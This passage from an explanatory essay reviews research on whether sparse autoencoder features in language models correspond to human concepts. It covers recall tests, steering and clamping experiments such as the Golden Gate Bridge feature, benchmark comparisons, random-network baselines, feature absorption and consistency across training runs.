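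Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to recall for thousands of features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar ones, without giving it a label for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it is active. In a dictionary of about a million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth.

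The language model might have written bad snippets, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare snippets with real examples without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the 62 snippets that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of snippets that do activate the feature. The features had therefore failed to activate on texts that should have activated them.

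On these numbers, only about 6% of the features with good labels have a serious problem, but the true share may well be higher. Almost 80% of the features that Tian and colleagues sampled dropped out before the test because they were too rare or were inactive on shortened snippets, which the researchers acknowledge may favour simpler features. The new snippets also imitate the old ones. If a feature is active only on tourists' descriptions of the bridge at sunset, the language model will write more of those, and the feature can score perfectly even if it is inactive on every engineering report about the bridge.

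Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem, since average sensitivity fell as the dictionaries grew. (One known cause of low recall is absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the instances.)

### What happens when researchers raise the feature

Clamping a feature means holding its strength at a chosen value, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues consider the results compelling evidence that their labels fit how the model uses the features. They had based each label only on texts where the feature was active, then clamped the feature in texts where it was inactive. If the bridge label had been arbitrary, the model would have been unlikely to start talking about the bridge.

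This is a fair argument, and it shows that the feature's direction has something to do with the bridge. But the direction might promote outputs about the bridge even if the feature doesn't detect the bridge in inputs. Clamping overrides the feature's reading weights, which normally set its strength. On text where the feature is inactive, clamping would therefore have exactly the same effect even if the reading weights were useless. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the activating texts are separate evidence that the reading weights work. But these results alone don't show that the model relies on this direction when it answers an ordinary question about the bridge.

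The direction might also stand for a broader or related topic. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a transit infrastructure feature that is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. When asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the model normally recommends walking. With the transit feature set to five times its maximum, it recommended walking *across the bridge*. Someone who saw only that answer might well label the feature "bridges". Similarly, a feature for San Francisco or for famous landmarks could make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, because the bridge is so closely associated with both.

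Alternatively, the behaviour may come from the extreme setting. At ten times the feature's maximum, the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training. In most language models, these layers also rescale the activations before using them, so one huge component can leave the rest with little effect. The result may reveal little about what the feature does at ordinary strength, since Claude can normally discuss the Golden Gate Bridge without claiming to be it.

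Some of the other steering results are harder to explain away. One feature is active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in English prose. It is also active on other coding errors, such as division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's activation, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model predicted the output 3 for a program that adds 1 and 2, despite the misspelling in the program. When they raised the activation of a feature for addition, the model predicted that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

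A direction that only promotes words about errors or sums would not produce the right number for a given program. These effects depend on the rest of the input in the way the concept requires, which is much better evidence that the model uses the feature as the concept. The evidence still comes from a few chosen prompts and extreme settings, such as negative feature strengths, which never occur in normal operation.

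### Coffee, coffins and tea

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Under their working criterion, a feature must be reliably active on instances of a concept, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output.

A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active in sentences more closely related to coffee. It missed some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". Increasing the feature's activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

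Other features matched their labels less well. One in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues reduced the feature's activation and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". So the feature's activations and effects fit each other, and only the label is wrong. If they had steered the model only on prompts about drinks, the results could easily have seemed to confirm the label. A feature with a label about Morocco responded to "mor" in the same way, including in "morsel" and "morals".

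Steering sometimes produced the wrong concept. Raising a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a higher setting produced tennis. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a setting of 5 but hot tea at 6. Ronge and colleagues suspect that the model was starting to break down, since its grammar began to deteriorate at 8, but the feature's direction might instead represent something like hot drinks. A feature for pigeons, which is active on "Racing Pigeon", made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird at all three settings they tried.

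The labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should fit it especially well. The feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five sets. The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

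These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often labels or steering fail. The dictionaries are also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and layer 29 is close to the output, where a feature for the first letters of a word is not very surprising. But the examples do show that success with one feature doesn't guarantee success with the next, even if its label looks just as good.

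### Choosing features for their effects

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, measures steering more systematically. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer follows the user's instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In the most famous kind of steering result, a model fluently declares itself a bridge. If it did this in response to a question about groceries, it might get 2 for the concept and 2 for fluency but 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score would be 0.

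Simpler methods often steered models better than sparse features did on AxBench, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). One such method averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers with the difference. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concludes from AxBench and similar comparisons that sparse autoencoders generally do worse than these simpler methods. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in most of their few case studies, where this averaging method failed to steer the model as expected even when the feature succeeded. However, they had computed the averages from only the handful of examples they used to find each feature, and they warned that the features' advantage might not hold more widely.

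A feature with an accurate label can still get a poor steering score. The simple method builds a direction for a concept from examples of it, while someone using a sparse autoencoder has to choose from the features that training happened to produce. One reply to AxBench is titled *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*. In *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. Very few features are both, so the feature most active on texts about a concept will often be a bad choice for steering towards it, and a benchmark that chooses features this way may underrate the autoencoder.

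An example from Templeton and colleagues shows that a model's most active features can differ from those that most affect its output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked at why it gave "sad" a higher probability than "happy" as the next word. The most active features included one for the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". But the two features whose ablation had the largest effect were for the wish to be alone and for sadness.

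Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They then ranked the autoencoders by automated interpretability score and by AxBench's steering score. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.298, which is the share of autoencoder pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

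Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised average steering scores by 52.52% over Arad and colleagues' method of selection, but the scores no longer correlated with interpretability. This suggests that a dictionary's interpretability score is a poor guide to how well its features steer. The comparisons were between whole dictionaries, so well-labeled features might still steer better than badly labeled ones within a dictionary.

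Ronge and colleagues think that AI safety should put less weight on what a feature represents and more on what changing it reliably does. They point out that regulators can approve a drug based on its effects on patients without knowing every mechanism. This makes sense for controlling a model, but it leaves open what the feature represents, which matters for explaining the model's behaviour.

### One feature, many effects

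Features would be easier to use for both control and explanation if their effects were consistent across contexts. Hoang and colleagues tested this by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. If a feature promotes the same words every time, the changes should point in the same direction. Ablation also avoids extreme settings, since it sets a feature to zero, its usual value on most inputs.

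They applied this test to features of Gemma-2-2B that seem to be involved in identifying which country a city belongs to. Across three kinds of autoencoder, 10,632 of these features had enough data, and only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. They also tested features selected for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt or translating one, and only 3 of 239 cases had a consistent direction.

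Although the features had no consistent direction, they still affected the model's output. In one task, the model has to apply a rule from the prompt that pairs certain words with an answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% when Hoang and colleagues removed nine of the selected features together, but averaged 93.6% when they instead removed nine similarly active features.

A feature without a consistent effect may still represent a concept, but I expect a feature that the model uses as a concept to have a consistent effect.

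If the Golden Gate Bridge feature works as the concept of the bridge, removing it should make the model less likely to answer "San Francisco" when the question is about location and "orange" when it is about paint. Hoang and colleagues explain the copying features in a similar way, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to favour a different word in each. Their result is therefore more of a problem for steering with a fixed direction than for the idea that features represent concepts. The exact counts depend on their thresholds, and more than half of the country features fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

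Another problem is that steering one concept can change others. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy), so that they could check all four whenever they steered one. By the usual standards, the features separated the concepts well. Most features tracked only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

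They then took the feature that best tracked each value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its maximum. Classifiers on the model's final layer measured how much each concept changed. The intended change occurred, but for all three kinds of autoencoder in their main comparison, the unintended changes in other concepts added up to more on average. In the worst case, the intended change was about a quarter as large as the others combined.

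When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects come from each feature on its own rather than from interactions between features. The test sentences were artificial and the steering was strong, which may exaggerate the problem. Even so, a feature that tracks a single concept in the input can change several concepts in the output.

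### What an intervention licenses

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions such experiments support. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. Associational claims concern what occurs together, such as a feature's activity and mentions of a bridge. Interventional claims concern what happens when someone changes the feature. Counterfactual claims concern a single case, such as whether the model would have answered a particular prompt differently if the feature had been off. Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support a claim higher up the ladder.

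Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If editing the activations makes the model refuse, they can claim that this edit changes refusals under the conditions they tested. They cannot claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

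Joshi and colleagues also argue that neither labels nor interventions can determine a feature's meaning precisely, because several hypotheses may fit the same results. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the data cannot distinguish a sentiment feature from a topic feature. Comparisons with random baselines matter for the same reason, since Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with frozen random parts can match trained ones in causal editing.

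In the published results, strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature reliably indicate the bridge. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge on the prompts that Templeton and colleagues tried. To show that the model uses the feature as the concept of the bridge, researchers would need experiments in which the rival explanations predict different results.

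Researchers could, for example, ask the model about the bridge's colour and the strait it crosses, check that the feature is active at its ordinary strength, and run the same prompts again with the feature ablated. If the feature stands for the bridge, these answers should get worse, while answers about Alcatraz and the Brooklyn Bridge should not. If it stands for San Francisco, the answers about Alcatraz should also get worse. If it stands for famous bridges, the answers about the Brooklyn Bridge should get worse too. If the feature only makes the bridge's name more likely, the model should still answer that the bridge is orange. If ablation has no effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might get the same information from several related features.

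## Interpretable features in random networks

Before training, a language model has random weights and predicts text very badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that sparse autoencoders trained on random networks often get interpretability scores close to those from fully trained networks. So a feature can have a good label because of the input text or the labelling method, even if the network has learned nothing.

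### How a language model scores a label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compute automated interpretability scores in a typical way. For each feature, they collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a short description of what these have in common. They then assemble 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, at varying strengths, and half of which are random passages that don't. A separate instance of GPT-4o mini is given the description but not the activations, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

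A label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a feature activates on the word "papers" and its label is "academic writing". The judge recognises 35 of the 50 activating passages, missing those about abrasive papers and car papers, and correctly rejects 48 of the 50 non-activating passages. The label scores 0.83, although the feature detects a word rather than a topic.

Heap and colleagues mainly use a variant called fuzzing, which tests individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing again gives 0.5.

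### Trained and random versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues compared five versions of models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
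| Step 0 | random, as they were before training | random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | trained |
| Control | trained | new random noise every time a token occurs |

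The researchers trained separate autoencoders on different layers of each version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, with 32 features active per token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and evaluated the labels for 100 random features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlap, while the control is close to chance. The random networks also score similarly to the trained one on standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much text or changing the size of its dictionary gives similar results.

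The scores sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. They were relatively low for random versions of the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that they did so for single-layer networks. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew, which is worrying because the models people most want to understand are large.

One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, running shoes or medical training devices. A feature of one re-randomised version is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The "trainers" feature doesn't distinguish a coach from a shoe, so it matches a string of letters rather than any of the concepts that the word expresses. The feature can be named, but the network can't be said to use it as a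 concept, because the network's predictions are very poor with or without it.

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, and they found a simple measure that does separate the two. For each feature, they added up its activation on every distinct token in its strongest examples and calculated what share, p, of the total fell on each. They then took the entropy of these shares:

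H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if the feature is active only on "trainers", and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens.

In the trained network, entropy rises in later layers, where features respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random networks, it tends to be lower and does not rise in the same way. Only the trained network has features with both high entropy and a good interpretability score. These features are active on many different words that a short description can still cover, as one would expect of a feature for a topic or an idea. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the control has the highest entropy and its features are close to unpredictable.

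### Structure from the text or from the architecture

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random networks have features that are so easy to label. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the strengths z equal to zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

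Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and still sparse, so an autoencoder can learn the new directions and recover the same components. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so this argument does not apply to them exactly, but a toy network with such steps preserved the structure fairly well.

The other reason is that the architecture itself may make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, through a small random network. Autoencoders could rebuild the network's output with sparser codes than they needed for its input. The same happened with ordinary word vectors.

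They leave open which reason matters more, but the control suggests that the architecture is not enough for a good label. The control has the same layers as an ordinary transformer, but each token enters as different noise each time, so a label has nothing to refer to and the features score close to chance. An experiment with chess also suggests that the text matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are sparse in the text itself. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

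In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the finding, a commenter summarises replies from other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. According to this summary, the results are valid, but the labelling method may explain part of them. The commenter is also unsurprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

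### Where automatic labels go wrong

Some of the labels in Heap and colleagues' examples are poor. One feature of a random network is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. "The text 'Stark'" would be a better label for these three examples. A feature with a simple pattern can therefore get a low score because its label is poor.

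Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied such failures in 16,384 features from one layer of the open model Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and each label received three scores. Three researchers experienced in interpretability then inspected a sample of features using a visual tool, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

Kim and colleagues distinguish between faults in the label and faults in the feature. A label can miss a shared spelling, as in the "Stark" example, or a shared topic or tone. A feature can be noisy, meaning that the passages that activate it have no coherent pattern for a label to describe. Two features can also divide a concept arbitrarily. One feature in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state", which the first seemed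 to leave out. Each feature had a faithful label, so the researcher noticed the problem only by reading their examples side by side. The three researchers put only 18 to 57 features in the category of arbitrary divisions, compared with 43 to 46% of all features in the noisy category and 45 to 51% in the well-explained one.

Kim and colleagues tested how well scores alone could identify noisy features by applying fixed score thresholds to 233 features that at least one of the researchers had inspected. The thresholds classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy, while the researchers identified 67 to 87% as noisy.

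These numbers are rough. The threshold for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, although guessing should give about 0.5, and a stricter threshold might have passed fewer noisy features. One member of the team chose the reference labels, consulting a language model's reasoning, and the classifier's labels often differed from them. Still, the finding suggests that automated scores can be too high for bad features as well as too low for good ones.

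### Recovering directions that the researchers chose

To have known features to check against, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from directions they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders with the ideal settings, namely 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. A direction counted as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

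In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were active on about 6% of the data points and others on only three in a million. Three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%.

These designs explain more of the data than the 7 to 9% suggests, because they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 9% of directions account for about 60% of all activations. An autoencoder that finds only those will explain much of the data, but it will have no features for most of the rare concepts.

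In the simpler version, all directions were equally frequent, so frequency can't explain the results. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while two of the other designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU found different directions that rebuilt the data reasonably well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the components that produced the data.

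How often this happens in real networks is harder to say. Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. A standard autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly at the right level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues consider their larger ratio of directions to dimensions more realistic. However, their test has one active direction for every five dimensions, while the autoencoders they trained on a real model typically used one active feature for every 14 dimensions.

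### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from the middle of the open model Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines. In the frozen decoder, the writing directions stay at their random starting values. In the frozen encoder, the reading weights are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the writing side. In the soft-frozen decoder, each writing direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

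Unlike Heap and colleagues, they used a fully trained language model. Its activations contain what it has learned, so even a random reading of them can pick up some of that. The comparison tests whether *training the autoencoder* adds anything, but provides little evidence about whether the model has concepts.

On three common tests, the best baselines came close to the trained autoencoder:

- Interpretability was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder.
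- Sparse probing was 0.69 against 0.72. This test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately it does so. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Causal editing was 0.73 against 0.72.

The causal editing result matters most for the evidence from steering, because the test intervenes on the model's features. It takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Training selects which features to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. If a partly random autoencoder does as well as a trained one, a successful edit does not show that the features are the model's own concepts.

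The baselines may succeed partly because the dictionaries have 73,728 features. A search through that many for the one that best tracks sentiment will probably find something useful, even if none represents sentiment itself. Similarly, an edit that can combine many features doesn't need any one of them to represent a country. Steering a single labeled feature is a different test, and these results don't show that a random feature would do as well on it.

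### How random the baselines are

The three headline scores come from more than one baseline, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder produced the 0.69 for sparse probing but scored only 0.55 on causal editing, where the 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Let r be the random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The baseline allows the direction

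d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine with u is 0.6. Training can set u to any direction at right angles to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to r. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given target. A soft-frozen direction can therefore be far closer to a learned target than a random direction is likely to be.

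Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline is very unlikely to align with a given feature of the model. They calculate that the chance of a given direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting point is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.6 may be close enough to have much of the right effect.

Their results with stricter limits help test this. All the autoencoders below used the BatchTopK design on the same layer. The second column gives the highest cosine a direction can reach with a target perpendicular to its starting direction.

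| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with the target | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Causal editing gets worse the less the directions can change during training, and the largest drop comes when they can't change at all. The small learned part of each direction therefore seems to account for much of the editing performance. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail completely on the intended fact and leave every other fact alone, so the frozen decoder's 0.56 is weak. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, still well short of 0.72.

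The results from other layers are less informative for the same reason. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the middle of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. The similar scores show little, because the fully trained autoencoders hardly succeeded at the task themselves.

The sparse probing result is a stronger criticism, because no part of the frozen decoder's directions is learned. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder scored 0.702, against 0.704 for the trained autoencoder. In the later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the gap was wider, at 0.73 against 0.81. But the frozen decoder still has trained reading weights, which determine when a feature activates. Only the frozen encoder has random reading weights, and it scored 0.64 with BatchTopK, which is above chance but clearly below 0.72.

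The reading weights matter even more for the interpretability score, which depends only on when a feature activates. The soft-frozen decoder can learn its reading weights freely, so it is not surprising that its features are easy to label. In the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. So the score does distinguish learned features from random ones when the reading weights are random.

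The objection removes most of the support for the claim that partly random autoencoders match trained ones on interpretability and causal editing. The trained autoencoders' scores still don't prove that they learned real features, since the stricter baselines achieve part of those scores. Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests fit this reading. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three training runs per version.

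### A narrower claim and a test that random features fail

The February 2026 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders do not reliably break down a model's internal mechanisms. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims only that current measures are not enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. In the later text, Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each measure separately. The evidence supports the later, narrower claim much better than the preprint's conclusion.

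Trained features do clearly beat random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match items such as terms in different languages or entries in formal mathematics. As a check, the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and the same sparsity. They decided in advance that their claim would stand if the trained features were significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The trained features were better in 16 of 17 and tied on a programming task.

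The measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained features scored 0.10 to 0.55 higher than the random ones in formal mathematics, and 0.07 to 0.30 higher on knowledge graphs and terms in different languages. The random features also did worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task. So training the autoencoder adds information useful for matching, although these tasks do not test whether a person would recognise any single feature as a concept. Researchers have tested a score based on perturbing features against known categories, and it also passes a check against random baselines.

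## First letters and bird attributes as tests against known categories

A program can check whether each token in a language model's vocabulary begins with S, and people can label which bird photographs show a striped breast. Researchers then know which tokens or photographs belong to the category before they look at any feature, so they can count both those the feature misses and those it wrongly includes.

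### Why an S feature can be inactive on "short"

David Chanin and colleagues used first letters in this way in their 2024 paper *A is for Absorption*. They found a pattern they called absorption, in which features that seem to mean "starts with S" were inactive on some S-words and a more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", was active instead.

The training objective rewards absorption. Suppose that the network represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "the word *short*" by a direction c, both of length one and at right angles. On "short", the activation vector is then

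x = p + c

A person would want one feature for each direction. Two such features, each with strength 1, rebuild x exactly with a penalty of 2λ. But the "short" feature could instead have the direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. It would then rebuild x exactly on its own with a strength of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41λ. On every other S-word, the S feature's contribution and penalty would stay the same. Training therefore favours the dictionary whose S feature is inactive on "short".

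The saving is the same as for Lewis Smith's red circle, but here the cheaper dictionary needs no extra features.

A standard autoencoder can easily compute the strengths. If the S feature's reading weights are p − c, its strength is 1 on an ordinary S-word and 0 on "short". The "short" feature can read only c but write both c and p. Every text that activates it would contain "short", so a reader couldn't tell from those texts that the feature also carries information about the first letter.

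Combining the features lowers the sparsity penalty without adding error only because "short" always starts with S. If c also occurred in words with other first letters, the combined direction would wrongly add p to them. The same saving is possible for any category that lies wholly inside another, and human taxonomies are made of such categories. A beagle is a dog, a mammal and an animal. If the network had a perpendicular direction for each of the four, separate features would add 4 to the penalty on every beagle, whereas a single combined feature would add √4, or 2. The objective can thus discourage separate features for the levels of a taxonomy, and the pressure grows with the number of levels. Keeping only the K strongest features creates a similar pressure, because a general feature takes up one of the K places.

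Absorption is thus one way low recall can make ablation misleading. For example, a feature for lies in general could be inactive on a kind of lie that has its own feature.

### Splitting and hedging

Absorption leaves the general feature in place, with gaps, while splitting replaces it with several narrower features in a larger dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the narrow features as together covering roughly the same set of inputs as the broad one. They hardly overlap, because the training objective discourages several features from being active at once. An S feature might split into one for capital S and one for small s. People have both concepts too, so splitting is mainly a problem for someone who expects one feature per concept.

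A dictionary can also be too small. Chanin and other colleagues described the result in 2025 as hedging. If two concepts often occur together and there is room for only one of them, its feature may take on some of the other as well. Suppose that a quarter of the pictures with a bicycle also show a helmet, and that the dictionary has a feature only for bicycles. If the feature adds nothing but the bicycle direction, the reconstruction misses a squared distance of 1 in a quarter of the pictures, or 0.25 on average. If it also adds a quarter of the helmet direction to every picture with a bicycle, the average falls to

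¾ × (¼)² + ¼ × (¾)² ≈ 0.19

The reconstruction improves, but the bicycle feature now adds a little helmet to pictures that have none. So small dictionaries tend to mix concepts and large ones tend to split them. There may be no size at which every human concept has its own feature.

### Different features from the same data

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start can produce a different dictionary, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose pointed out in 2025. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that two dictionaries of the standard design, trained on the same data, sometimes share as little as 30% of their features. Patrick Leask and colleagues also argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, since larger dictionaries break up the features of smaller ones. If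 so, someone who labels every feature in one dictionary has described one of many ways to divide up the activations.

Song and colleagues reply that researchers can measure consistency and improve it. They pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. The average is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions, in whatever order. (The sign of the cosine does not count.)

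They applied this measure to seven designs, each with 16,384 features, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M. The best design, TopK, reached about 0.80. They chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so this score is closer to the best attainable than to what one should expect of a published dictionary. They also had a language model label the paired features and rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 (83% of the total) averaged 8.3 in a sample, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

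Rare features were less consistent. The 33 most frequent ones had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest. Many of the concepts people most want to find are rare in ordinary text, so the average of 0.80 may overstate how consistent their features are.

Dictionaries from different training runs can disagree even when each closely matches the known directions. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 features on an artificial dataset with 80 known directions. The known directions had an average cosine of 0.95 with their best-matching features, but the dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. When a dictionary has more features than there are directions, several features can be good candidates for the same direction, and each run can learn different ones.

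Consistency between runs does not imply a match with human concepts either. The objective and the data create the incentive for absorption, and both are the same in every run, so two dictionaries could agree perfectly on an S feature that is inactive on "short".

### Nested dictionaries and concept hierarchies

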